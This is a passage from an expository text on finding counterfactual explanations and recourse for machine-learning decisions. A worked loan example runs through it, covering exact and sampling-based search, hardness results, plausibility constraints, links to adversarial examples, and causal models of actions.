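| 0.5 | no | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | no | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | no | 0.875 and 1 |
| 0.9375 | yes | 0.875 and 0.9375 |

The true minimum is 0.933. After 18 questions, the range is narrower than 0.00001, the tolerance that Karimi and colleagues report for MACE. So MACE is exact only up to that tolerance, and an error that small hardly matters for a loan.

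If the closest approval is proven to be at a distance of 0.93, the bank refuses everyone closer to the applicant than that. Karimi and colleagues warn that she could use this to infer that a similar friend was refused too, and that someone who collected enough closest counterfactuals could reconstruct the model. A tester can use the same distance as a local measure of the model's robustness, because it shows how much this one input can change before the decision does.

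For a single decision tree, we can find the closest counterfactual exactly, without a general solver, by checking every leaf that gives the desired outcome. Each path from the root to a leaf sets a range for some of the features. Suppose a tree approves anyone with an income of at least $60,000, and also anyone with no missed payments and at least 4 years in the job. The applicant can reach the first leaf with a $20,000 raise, at an L1 distance of 1.33, or the second by clearing the missed payment and staying 2 more years, at 1.67, so the raise is the closest counterfactual.

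A forest is much harder to search because its trees vote on the prediction, and a change that gains one tree's vote may lose another's. A hundred trees with ten leaves each have 10^100 combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because no input can reach all the leaves in them. Neural networks built from ReLU units have the same difficulty. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a solver has to consider two cases for each unit, which makes about 10^15 combinations for 50 units.

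Solvers can rule out many combinations without examining them, and they keep improving. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, estimate that better algorithms and hardware have together made solving mixed-integer linear programs a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. But if every extra unit doubled the work, a millionfold speed-up would allow only 20 more units in the same time. Ahmed and colleagues name exponential growth on deep models and large datasets as the main weakness of this family. As models grow, the guarantee still holds in principle, but users increasingly run out of time before the solver finishes.

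### Searching with queries alone

When only predictions are available, the simplest approach is to try many altered inputs. Growing Spheres, an algorithm from 2017, does this in widening shells around the factual input:

```
r ← starting radius
draw n random points within distance r of x
while any of them gets the desired decision
    r ← r / 2
    draw n new random points within distance r of x
inner ← r
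repeat
    draw n random points at distances between inner and inner + r from x
    if any of them gets the desired decision
        c ← the closest such point
        for each changed feature of c, smallest change first
            restore its original value if the decision still holds
        return c
    inner ← inner + r
until inner reaches its limit
return "nothing found"
```

The first loop shrinks the sphere until it seems to contain no counterfactual, and the second expands it until one turns up. The method works on any model, whether or not it has gradients. But a shell can contain a counterfactual that the n points all missed, so the result is only the closest one the search found.

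Artelt and Hammer point out that this kind of sampling works less well in high dimensions. If the boundary is flat, 1 in 4 random directions reaches it within twice the shortest distance when there are 3 features. With 30 features it is about 1 in 500, and with 100 features about 1 in 20 million. The fraction falls because most random directions in a high-dimensional space barely change the score.

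Genetic algorithms make better use of the results of earlier queries. They keep a population of candidates, rank them by the objective, combine features from the better ones and add random changes. For example, the model rejects both (60, 2, 1) and (40, 2, 0), but combining the income from the first with the missed payments from the second gives (60, 2, 0), which is approved with a score of 0.4. A random change might then lower the income to 50, which keeps the approval and brings the candidate closer to the applicant. Genetic algorithms can also handle categorical features, because they swap values and don't need to compute a slope. However, they need many queries and don't guarantee that the best candidate is the closest counterfactual.

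Surrogate-assisted methods use their queries to fit a simple model to the black box around the factual input, and then search the simple model. This makes the search easy, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the surrogate fits. Suppose the score from the bank's real model stopped rising after 4 years in the job. A linear surrogate fitted to applicants with 1 to 3 years would still put the counterfactual at 4.8 years, where the real model would reject the applicant with a score of −0.4. Querying the real model at that point would reveal the mistake but wouldn't provide a better counterfactual.

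### Real cases and trained generators

Another option is to search the records of past applicants for the nearest one with a different decision. This requires the data but no access to the model beyond its decision for each record. The bank should use the current model's decisions rather than those it made at the time, because otherwise it might give as an example someone the model would now refuse.

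Suppose the approved cases closest to the applicant are (45, 5, 1), at an L1 distance of 1.33, and (52, 3, 0), at 2.13. The first is a valid counterfactual that describes a real person, but it is farther away than the minimum distance of 0.93. Some methods therefore move from the factual input towards the real case and stop at the boundary. In this example, they stop at an income of $44,100 and 4.5 years in the job, at a distance of 1.10. This point is closer, but it no longer corresponds to anyone in the data. FACE avoids this by moving only between real cases, but its route is longer. Ahmed and colleagues note that all these methods depend on how dense and varied the dataset is, so someone unlike any past customer may get poor advice.

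All these methods run a new search for each person. Verma and colleagues use the term "amortized inference" for methods that do most of the computation once, in advance. For example, Mahajan and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to map refused cases to counterfactuals. This type of network compresses inputs into a few numbers and rebuilds inputs from them. Once trained, it can produce several counterfactuals for a new applicant without another optimisation. It was the only algorithm in the early review's table that could do this.

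Training a generator to produce counterfactuals normally requires gradients from the model being explained. Karimi and colleagues report that these methods are fast but find no counterfactual for some people and handle mixed feature types badly. Because the generator has learned what works for applicants in general, the counterfactual it produces for any one applicant may require a larger change than necessary or may not change the model's decision.

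Downs and colleagues built a generator that learns from the data without using the classifier, and Verma and colleagues found it unclear whether its outputs would get the desired decision. Running the classifier once on each output shows whether it gets that decision, but a person whose output fails needs another method.

Other methods in the representation-learning family still search separately for each person, but they search in the compressed space, mainly to keep the results realistic. This is most attractive for images and time series, where individual features mean little on their own. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* covers autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models used in this way, and groups them by how they change the usual way of generating samples.

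### When the closest counterfactual is out of reach

Better software alone would not give methods outside the solver family the guarantees they lack. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect proven results on how long any algorithm must take to find the closest counterfactual. The main distinction is whether an algorithm can run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one *NP-hard* problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

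| Model | Finding the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear threshold model | polynomial time |
| Monotonic model (raising a feature never pushes the decision the other way) | polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, continuous features, L2 | polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, continuous features, L1 | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-hard |
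| ReLU network | NP-hard |
| Several linear models, trees or ReLU networks combined | NP-hard |

Small changes to the problem can change whether a counterfactual is easy or hard to find. For nearest neighbours, replacing L2 distance with L1 is enough. For a linear model, the search is easy by itself but becomes hard if the counterfactual must also be plausible, as measured by a ReLU network. Amgoud and Cooper add that for models written as Boolean formulas, finding an explanation is NP-hard for most of the types they define. For several types, even checking whether a proposed explanation qualifies is hard in the worst case.

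An approximate answer is enough for most purposes, but even that can be hard to guarantee. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks can always come within a factor of about ln n of the shortest L1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons that factor is about 7, so an applicant who needed a $5,000 raise might hear that she needs a $35,000 raise.

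If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' objective within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, for any polynomial p. This holds with binary features for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive tree models and nearest neighbours.

The proofs start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition in a list. One can build a small network that outputs the target value only for choices that satisfy all the conditions, so finding a good counterfactual for that network means solving the 3-SAT problem.

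The theorems don't imply that applicants will get advice exponentially longer than necessary, because the exponential factor applies to the whole objective, including the prediction loss. One can build a network whose loss for missing the target is arbitrarily large, so even a very loose guarantee would require hitting the target whenever that is possible. A bank usually has approved applicants on file and can use one of them as a valid counterfactual, but it may be unable to prove in a reasonable time that no closer one exists.

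These results have other limitations. They describe the worst case, and Vidal and Ferry stress that solvers often handle large instances of NP-hard problems within seconds or minutes. Most of the results assume yes-or-no features, and Artelt and colleagues say that continuous features such as income remain largely unexplored. They also found no results for counterfactuals that respect causal relations between features, a gap they call "alarming" given how people use counterfactuals as advice.

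For many applications, they recommend accepting a counterfactual with reasonable properties rather than searching for the best one. Where an exact answer is essential, they would restrict the choice of model instead. Accepting a reasonable counterfactual seems sensible for a refusal letter, because the reader can rarely tell a distance of 0.93 from one of 1.10.

What it means to call a counterfactual "the closest" therefore depends on the search method. An exact solver can prove the claim for one model, one distance measure and one set of constraints. A gradient method or a genetic algorithm returns the closest counterfactual it found, but a closer one may exist. An exact solver that runs out of time can still bound the minimum distance. If it has found a counterfactual at a distance of 1.10 and ruled out anything below 0.85, the bank knows that the change it recommends is at most 30% larger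 than necessary.

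## Keeping generated inputs realistic

A search for the closest counterfactual stops at the decision boundary, even if no real case has come near that point. The refused applicant could get her loan with an income of $75,000 and 2 years in her job. Neither figure is unusual by itself, but the two may very rarely occur together. Suppose that, among past customers who had one missed payment and repaid their loans, income averages $60,000 with a standard deviation of $15,000, time in the job averages 6 years with a standard deviation of 2, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. If they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the density of such customers at $75,000 and 2 years is about a hundred-thousandth of its peak, compared with 30% of the peak at $40,000 and 4.8 years.

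In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) explain that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near the decision boundary, so an applicant who follows advice that puts her in such a region may get a loan she can't repay.

For an image classifier, the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary is usually too faint to see. For example, a linear classifier might take images of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and have weights that are all 0.01 in size. If an image's score is 2 short of the boundary, changing each of the 50,176 pixels by 0.004 in the helpful direction adds 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 2. Each pixel changes by roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The loan model has only three features, so a change to its input can't be spread across thousands of values.

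Real classifiers aren't linear, and researchers still dispute why such inputs exist. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a more general reason why a search finds them. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier often errs on such inputs because it has to extrapolate.

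### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The same search can produce both counterfactual advice and adversarial attacks. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) treats the two as formally equivalent and says they differ in what their features mean. An applicant can understand a change of income, but a list of 50,176 brightness changes wouldn't explain a decision to anyone.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out how close the algorithms are. For a linear score with weights w, Wachter and colleagues' method under squared L2 distance changes the input by

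m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

where m is the gap between the target score and the current one, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ now multiplies the distance instead of the prediction loss. DeepFool, aiming for the boundary, changes it by m · w / ‖w‖². Both move in the same direction, and the lengths agree as λ approaches zero. (The paper gives a nonzero λ for exact agreement, but its own formula allows this only in the limit.) On the loan model with MAD-scaled features, DeepFool's step leads to exactly the L2 counterfactual found earlier. For a neural network, the result holds only as far as a linear approximation does.

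Pawelczyk and colleagues compared explanation and attack methods on tabular data about income, bail and credit, letting every feature change. For a neural network trained on the bail data, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The average rank correlation was 0.97 between two gradient methods, Wachter and colleagues' explanation method and the DeepFool attack. It was 1.00 after rounding between two methods that search with a generative model, one built for explanation and one for attack. Between the gradient methods and the generative ones, it was 0.65 to 0.71. The output therefore depended more on whether the search was restricted to realistic inputs than on whether the method was designed for explanation or attack.

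Freiesleben nevertheless rejects the idea that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. He imagines a classifier that is right about every input that has a correct label. Such a model has counterfactuals, since a 3 can be changed until it really is a 9, but it has no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same. He also rejects distinguishing them by purpose, because an attacker may want realistic inputs and a developer may learn from unrealistic ones. He instead defines an adversarial example as an input the model gets wrong, as when a loan applicant gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has.

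His second, less important criterion is distance. A counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original input, because a larger change may include features that had no influence on the prediction, whereas an adversarial example still works if it is further away than necessary. This criterion would exclude much of what researchers now call counterfactuals, since nearly all methods that aim for realism accept a greater distance to achieve it.

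A search for counterfactuals has no correct labels to check against, so it can't apply Freiesleben's first criterion, but it can use a record of real inputs. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) says counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples because nothing guarantees that they are plausible. Researchers have tried several ways to guarantee plausibility.

### Pulling the search towards real cases

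A prototype method adds a term to the objective that pulls the counterfactual towards a typical case of the desired class. Van Looveren and Klaise's 2019 version compresses the inputs with an autoencoder, finds the nearest cases of that class in the compressed space, and uses their average as the prototype. Averaging can produce an unrealistic prototype. For example, the average of two approved customers at (45, 5, 1) and (52, 3, 0) has 0.5 missed payments. If a class consists of two separate clusters, the average may also fall in the gap between them.

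In *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026) reduce the counterfactual's mean distance to the 10 nearest series in the target class, rather than its distance to an average series. They measure distance by dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or shrinks one series in time to match the other, so two heartbeats of the same shape count as similar even if one comes slightly later. They use a smoothed version of DTW to compute the gradient.

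On a dataset of heartbeats, their counterfactuals had an average DTW distance of 0.016 from the target class, against 0.064 for Glacier, which searches with an autoencoder, and 0.302 for M-CELS, which copies in influential stretches of a real series. All of their counterfactuals changed the classifier's decision, compared with 23% of Glacier's and 97% of M-CELS's. But they altered the original series three times as much as Glacier's did and six times as much as M-CELS's, measured by L1. Their method also minimises DTW, which gives it an advantage in the DTW comparison. A separate outlier test flagged none of their counterfactuals or Glacier's, and 12% of M-CELS's. On earthquake data, M-CELS had a lower DTW distance than their method, although it changed the decision in only 17% of cases.

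FACE asks for more than a realistic endpoint: it also requires a route to that endpoint through realistic cases. It works as follows:

1. Connect every pair of training cases that lie close enough together, leaving out forbidden changes such as a fall in age.
2. Give each connection between cases i and j the cost −log p(midpoint) × ‖x_i − x_j‖, where p is the estimated density, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
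3. Mark as possible targets the cases that get the desired decision with enough confidence and lie in a dense enough region.
4. Find the cheapest route from the factual input to any target with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

FACE gives a direct step of length 1 with a density of 0.01 at its midpoint a weight of 4.6. Two steps of length 0.7 through a region with a density of 0.5 have a total weight of 0.97, so FACE selects the detour. When Poyiadzi and colleagues applied it to a handwritten 0 with 8 as the target, the route passed through other zeros before it reached an 8. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) combines the same kind of path weighting with a Bayesian network, a model of how features depend on one another. Each stop on a FACE route is a different person or image, so the route shows that such cases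 exist but not that anyone has moved from one to the next.

### Requiring a minimum density

Artelt and Hammer, in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), write the requirement into the search as a hard limit:

min over x′: d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ and p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ

Here p(x′ | y′) is the density of the desired class at x′, and δ is the lowest density allowed. They estimate the density with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters. The sum would make the problem non-convex, so they replace it with its largest term. Each cluster then allows the points inside an ellipsoid,

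(x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ) ≤ r

where μ is the cluster's centre, Σ describes its spread and correlations, and r depends on δ and the cluster. The method solves one problem per cluster and keeps the closest answer. Since the largest term can't exceed the sum, any answer is certain to meet the threshold under the fitted mixture. Whether the mixture fits the real population is another matter.

With the applicant's missed payments held at 1, we can set δ to the median density of the customers who repaid, which is half the peak for a Gaussian with two features. The closest counterfactual fails because its density is only 30% of the peak. The closest one that passes has an income of about $43,000 and 4.6 years in the job, at an L1 distance of 1.05 instead of 0.93. The income rises because people with that much time in the job usually earn more than $40,000. This threshold is strict, though, since half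 of the customers who repaid would fail it.

Gaussian clusters describe data with many features poorly. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, replace them in a method called PPCEF. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through a chain of reversible steps. If a step stretches a small region to twice its volume, the density there halves, so tracking the stretching gives the exact density under the model at any point. PPCEF then minimises

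d(x, x′) + λ · [max(0.5 + ε − P(y′ | x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)]

by following the gradient. P(y′ | x′) is the classifier's probability for the desired class, and ε is a small margin. Each penalty disappears once the counterfactual meets its requirement, so neither pushes it further than necessary. With λ = 1, only 46% of the counterfactuals on a two-feature toy dataset changed the decision, and with λ = 10, 99% did.

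Wielopolski and colleagues compared methods on small images of digits, classified by logistic regression, with δ again set from the median density of the training data:

| Method | Share above the density threshold | L1 distance | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.08 | 2.47 | 1.20 |
| Prototypes | 0.11 | 2.53 | 1.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.04 | 3.30 | 1.69 |
| Recombined real cases | 0.18 | 16.28 | 1.02 |
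| PPCEF | 1.00 | 8.27 | 1.12 |

The first column measures what PPCEF optimises, so PPCEF's large lead there is to be expected. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours. Values near 1 are normal, and much higher values indicate an outlier. By this measure, PPCEF is only slightly better than the plain method and slightly worse than prototypes, and its counterfactuals are over three times as far from the original inputs as those of either method. PPCEF has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 9 seconds for the whole test set compared with 651 seconds for the plain method.

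### Searching in a compressed space

Instead of penalising unrealistic inputs, a latent-space method tries to make them unreachable. An autoencoder's encoder m compresses an input into a few numbers, its *latent* representation, and the decoder g rebuilds an input from them. In Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, the method C-CHVAE searches for the smallest latent change v that alters the decision:

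min over v: ‖v‖, subject to f(g(m(x) + v)) ≠ f(x)

Suppose an autoencoder trained on the bank's customers has one latent number, and raising it by 1 adds $5,000 of income and 1 year in the job. Each unit raises the applicant's score by 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so she needs 2 units, which gives (50, 4, 1). No value of the latent number produces an income of $75,000 with 2 years in the job.

C-CHVAE samples latent points at growing distances from the original input, so it needs only the classifier's predictions. It also gives the autoencoder the features that must stay fixed, such as age, so that a 22-year-old's counterfactual resembles other people of her age. REVISE (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*) follows the gradient through the decoder and the classifier. It measures distance between the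 original and rebuilt features rather than between latent points. *CeFlow* (2023) replaces the autoencoder with a normalizing flow. Because a flow is reversible, it represents the original input exactly, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction may already differ from the input before the search begins.

A decoder can still produce values that contradict each other. For one credit card customer, REVISE suggested a latest bill of 2,060 and a highest bill over the last six months of 1,549, which is impossible if the latest bill falls within those months. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction themselves.

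Explicit rules can prevent such errors. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, which learns relations between features from data or takes them from an expert, and penalises counterfactuals that violate them. An expert can read and correct these relations, which is hardly possible with an autoencoder's weights. Bobek and colleagues tested DANCE on 140 datasets and report that it matched or beat existing methods on several criteria.

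*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines an autoencoder with penalties for breaking causal rules and for a high local outlier factor in the latent space. As defined there, the factor compares each counterfactual with other counterfactuals, so a tight cluster of unrealistic ones could pass as normal.

### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

For photographs, the usual generator is now a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, one adds noise to the factual image and uses the model to remove it, adjusting each step to raise the classifier's probability for the desired class. A penalty keeps the result close to the original. Adding a little noise preserves the layout and lets only details change, while adding more allows larger changes.

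An ordinary classifier isn't trained on half-noised images, so its gradient on them is mostly uninformative. DiME, from 2022, finishes the denoising at every step and takes the gradient from the clean result, which is slow. DVCE, from the same year, uses the diffusion model's quick estimate of the clean image instead. It also keeps the classifier's gradient close in direction to that of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, because an ordinary classifier's gradient often produces only faint noise. ACE, from 2023, runs an adversarial attack but noises and denoises the image each time before passing it to the classifier. This removes faint patterns, so the attack has to make larger changes. ACE then restores the original pixels wherever the change was small.

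Researchers usually judge the results by how often the decision changes and by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics that a separate network computes from generated and real images. A low distance means the images look realistic as a group, but it can't show whether the edits are the ones that mattered to the classifier.

### When realism hides what the model uses

A generator changes whatever usually changes together in the data, whether or not the classifier pays attention to it. Compare three loan models that all give the applicant a score of −1.4:

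| Model's score | Closest counterfactual under L1 | Latent-space counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| The original formula | (40, 4.8, 1) | (50, 4, 1) |
| 0.14 × income − 7 | (50, 2, 1) | (50, 4, 1) |
| 0.7 × years in job − 2.8 | (40, 4, 1) | (50, 4, 1) |

The second model ignores her time in the job and the third ignores her income, yet the latent search gives the same counterfactual for all three. With more latent numbers, the search could distinguish some of the models, but only along the directions in which real customers vary. The same problem arises with the classifier that misclassified a husky as a wolf because of the snow. A generator trained mostly on images of wolves in snow may change the dog's face as well as the background, and the viewer would conclude that the classifier had used the face.

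The problem is clearest with faint noise. Freiesleben discusses a theory that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't use. If so, a method that filters out these patterns removes part of what the classifier relies on and makes the classifier look more sensible than it is.

Some methods move even further from the model they are meant to explain. *Clarity* (2022) gets more realistic images than REVISE by replacing the image classifier with one trained directly on the latent space. This is reasonable if the bank or hospital then uses the new classifier, but otherwise the images explain a model that nobody uses. DVCE still checks the original classifier's decision, but its second classifier influences which changes appear.

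The counterfactual (50, 4, 1) remains valid because all three loan models approve it. That is enough for advising an applicant, who has little use for a description of how a model treats people who don't exist. A developer looking for faults also needs unrealistic inputs that cross the decision boundary, because they reveal what the classifier responds to when features that normally go together vary separately.

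Undoing the changes one at a time can also show afterwards which ones mattered. Under the income-only model, the approval remains when the years are set back to 2, so the extra years accompanied the change in income but didn't affect the decision. Under the original formula, undoing either change brings back the refusal. The partly restored inputs may be unrealistic, but that doesn't matter when testing the model. With images, someone first has to divide the edit into meaningful parts, such as the snow and the face.

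Altmeyer and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, ECCCo, in 2024. They object that when a separate generator learns what realistic inputs look like, the explanation may reflect the generator's knowledge instead of the classifier's. ECCCo uses the classifier's own outputs, with no separate generator, to measure how typical an input is of a class. It looks for counterfactuals that are typical by that measure and that the classifier assigns with little uncertainty. A counterfactual for the digit 8 should look like an 8 if the classifier has learned a good picture of one, and will look wrong if it has learned a poor one. A wrong-looking result is useful to the developer but doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

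## From a changed input to an action a person can take

The refused applicant would get her loan if her current employer raised her salary to $75,000, but not if she took a new job at that salary, because her years in the job would fall to 0. The search treats the features as independent, but an applicant can change them only through actions, many of which affect several features at once.

Karimi and colleagues distinguish the profile that would have got an applicant a loan from the actions that would have produced that profile. Finding the profile requires only the model, but finding the actions also requires knowing how the features affect one another. They think recommending actions should be the main aim of recourse, yet most of the algorithms in their survey find only profiles.

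### What a person can change

A feature is *actionable* if the person can change it directly, like a bank balance. A feature is *mutable* but not actionable if it can change but the person can't set it herself. A credit score, for example, rises when someone pays her debts regularly. *Immutable* features, such as birthplace, never change. The missed payment in the loan model is mutable but not actionable, because the applicant can't go back and pay on time. She can only wait until it drops off her record or, if the record is wrong, get the lender to correct it.

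Even an actionable feature may change only in certain ways. The applicant's years in the job can rise by only one per year, but they can drop to zero in a day. Some changes depend on others. In one of Karimi and colleagues' examples, a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought his blood pressure under control. A search can encode these conditions as logical constraints, but someone has to write them down, and they vary from person to person.

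Actionability is separate from plausibility. Karimi and colleagues imagine a Middle Eastern PhD student who can't get a US visa for a conference. Students with similar records from other countries do get visas, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student can't act on it. Conversely, someone may be able to make every recommended change but end up with a combination of features so rare that the model's prediction is unreliable.

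Distance is also a poor measure of effort. Saving $500 is harder than spending it, but a symmetric distance counts the two as equal. Ustun and colleagues measure effort by percentiles instead, and the logarithmic version of their measure depends on the share of people ranked higher. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile in school grades reduces that share from 50% to 45%, which changes its logarithm by 0.11. Moving from the 90th to the 95th halves the share, which changes its logarithm by 0.69. This fits the intuition that moving up is hardest near the top. But like the MAD, the measure describes a population rather than one applicant.

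### Working through a causal model

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations stating how each variable results from its causes and from unobserved factors. Suppose that one of the equations for the bank's customers is

income = 24 + 6 × years in job + 12 × course + u

*course* is 1 if someone has completed a professional course and 0 otherwise, and u stands for everything else that affects income. The 6 matches the earlier density example, where each extra year in the job went with about $6,000 more income among customers. We assume for now that staying in a job causes the higher pay.

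To predict what an action would do for one person, Karimi and colleagues use a three-step procedure developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. *Abduction* infers the unobserved factors from the facts. With 2 years in the job and no course, the equation gives the applicant an income of 36 + u. She earns 40, so u is 4.
2. *Action* sets the variable that she acts on. If she stays t more years, her years in the job become 2 + t.
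3. *Prediction* recomputes everything that depends on that variable, keeping u at 4. Her income becomes 24 + 6 × (2 + t) + 4 = 40 + 6t, and her score becomes −1.4 + 0.74t.

The score reaches 0 after about 1.9 years. The earlier search recommended 2.8 years because it held her income at $40,000 while she waited. The same procedure gives the results of other actions, all with the missed payment still on her record:

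| Action | Income ($1,000) | Years in job | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a raise to $75,000 | 75 | 2 | 0 | approve |
| Take a new job at $75,000 | 75 | 0 | −1.0 | refuse |
| Stay 1.9 more years | 51.4 | 3.9 | 0.01 | approve |
| Stay 2.8 more years | 56.8 | 4.8 | 0.67 | approve |
| Take the course | 52 | 2 | −0.92 | refuse |
| Take the course and stay 1.25 more years | 59.5 | 3.25 | 0.01 | approve |

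The raise replaces the income equation with "income = 75" and leaves her years in the job unchanged, because they don't depend on pay in this model. The new job sets both her income and her years in the job. The course shortens the wait by about eight months, but a search over the inputs to the bank's model could not have suggested it, because the course is not one of those inputs.

Choosing among such actions is again an optimisation problem:

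min over a in A(x): cost(a), subject to f(x(a)) = y′

A(x) is the set of actions this person can take, and x(a) is the profile that the three steps produce for action a. If no feature affects any other, x(a) is x plus the change, and the problem reduces to the searches described earlier.

The three steps calculate what her profile would be today if she had already been in the job longer. Using the result as advice assumes that the same action will have the same effect in future, and Karimi and colleagues note that other researchers have challenged this assumption. For example, if the $4,000 that makes up u was a one-off bonus, she will need about 2.1 years instead of 1.9. The bank may also have retrained its model by then.

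### When the causal graph is uncertain

A *causal graph* shows which variables affect which others. The bank's records may show that income and years in the job rise together, but this correlation alone can't establish which one causes the other. Karimi and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without a full specification of the causal relations.

If the applicant's pay doesn't depend on how long she stays, waiting 1.9 years leaves her score at −0.45 and she is refused again. Waiting 2.8 years works in either case. One response to uncertainty is to compute the outcome under every causal graph that experts consider possible and recommend an action that succeeds under all of them. Here that action is waiting 2.8 years, the original advice, which ignored causes altogether. It was safe because the side effect it ignored could only help her. If the advice had been to change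 jobs, ignoring the side effect would have led to another refusal.

Requiring success under every possible graph can make the advice needlessly demanding. In 2020, Karimi and other colleagues published a probabilistic version of recourse for cases where the graph is known but the equations are not. It puts a probability distribution over the equations and looks for the least demanding action with a high enough chance of working. If the bank is 90% sure that each extra year in the job adds at least $2,000 to the applicant's income, about 2.4 more years give her at least a 90% chance of approval.

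When the graph itself is unknown, an algorithm can try to learn it from data. FCx, the autoencoder method by Markou and colleagues, combines rules from experts with a graph learned by the PC algorithm. This standard algorithm uses statistical tests to find pairs of features that are independent once other features are taken into account. It removes the links between them and then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. FCx penalises counterfactuals in which linked features don't vary together or unlinked features do.

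This penalty is much weaker than the three-step calculation. Covariance has no direction, so the penalty treats a cause and its effect the same way. Features without a direct link can also vary together for legitimate reasons. If the course raises income and income raises savings, people who took the course will tend to have more savings, and the penalty would discourage that pattern.

The expert rules are more dependable but leave a lot undefined. One of them requires a person's age to rise if their education does, but doesn't specify how much. It may therefore not rule out a degree obtained in two months, which Markou and colleagues give as an example of absurd advice.

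### Getting approved and being able to repay

Causal recourse, as described so far, aims to change the bank's decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*, object that an action can lead to acceptance without improving the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Recommending such an action amounts to advising the applicant to game the model.

Suppose the loan model estimates the chance of repayment and counts years in the job only as a sign of steadiness. Staying longer then raises the applicant's income but doesn't make her any steadier. Compare two of her options:

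| Action | Chance of repayment according to the model | Actual chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 20% | refuse |
| Stay 1.9 more years | 50% | 28% | approve |
| Take the course | 28% | 28% | refuse |

Both actions improve her real chance of repaying by the same amount, and only by raising her income. The bank approves her after the wait because the model treats the extra years as evidence of steadiness. After the course, the model's estimate is correct and the bank refuses her.

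König and colleagues propose recommending only actions that are likely enough to bring about the real outcome, in this case repayment. They also propose using causal knowledge to build decision systems that remain accurate after people act on the advice, so that an applicant who really has improved can expect approval. This approach requires even more causal knowledge than ordinary recourse, because the model has to include the causes of repayment as well as the links between the features.

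It can also make the advice harder to follow. The applicant would need an income of $75,000 to bring her actual chance of repaying to 50%, and the course would get her only about a third of the way there. She may prefer the cheaper route to approval, and it's hard to blame her if the bank's threshold is unfair to her. But she also bears part of the cost if she takes out a loan she can't repay.

The difference also matters to the bank. Suppose 1,000 people reach the approval threshold without any advice and have a 50% chance of repaying. If another 1,000 reach it by waiting as advised, but their actual chance of repaying is 28%, the average falls to 39%. The bank might respond by requiring more years in the job or giving those years less weight, and either change would hurt steady applicants who never tried to influence their score. Research on *strategic classification* studies how to design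 models that anticipate such behaviour. A bank that bases its decisions on causes of repayment can publish its advice with less risk, because applicants who follow it become more likely to repay.

Advice that improves the real outcome for one person can fail when thousands follow it. The course might add $12,000 to the applicant's income because few of her competitors have taken it. If the bank recommends it to every refused applicant in the region, employers may no longer pay extra for it. The income equation describes the effect of one person taking the course while everyone else carries on as before, so it can't predict the effect of many people taking it.

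### When recourse costs one group more

Two applicants can have the same profile and score and still need different amounts of effort to get the loan. Suppose employers give members of one group raises of $6,000 a year and members of another group only $2,000. An applicant from each group has the profile (40, 2, 1). The bank's model doesn't use group membership, and both applicants are equally far from the decision boundary, but the first needs about 1.9 more years in the job and the second about 2.4. An audit that compared only distances would miss this difference, so some researchers define fair recourse in terms of causal effects.

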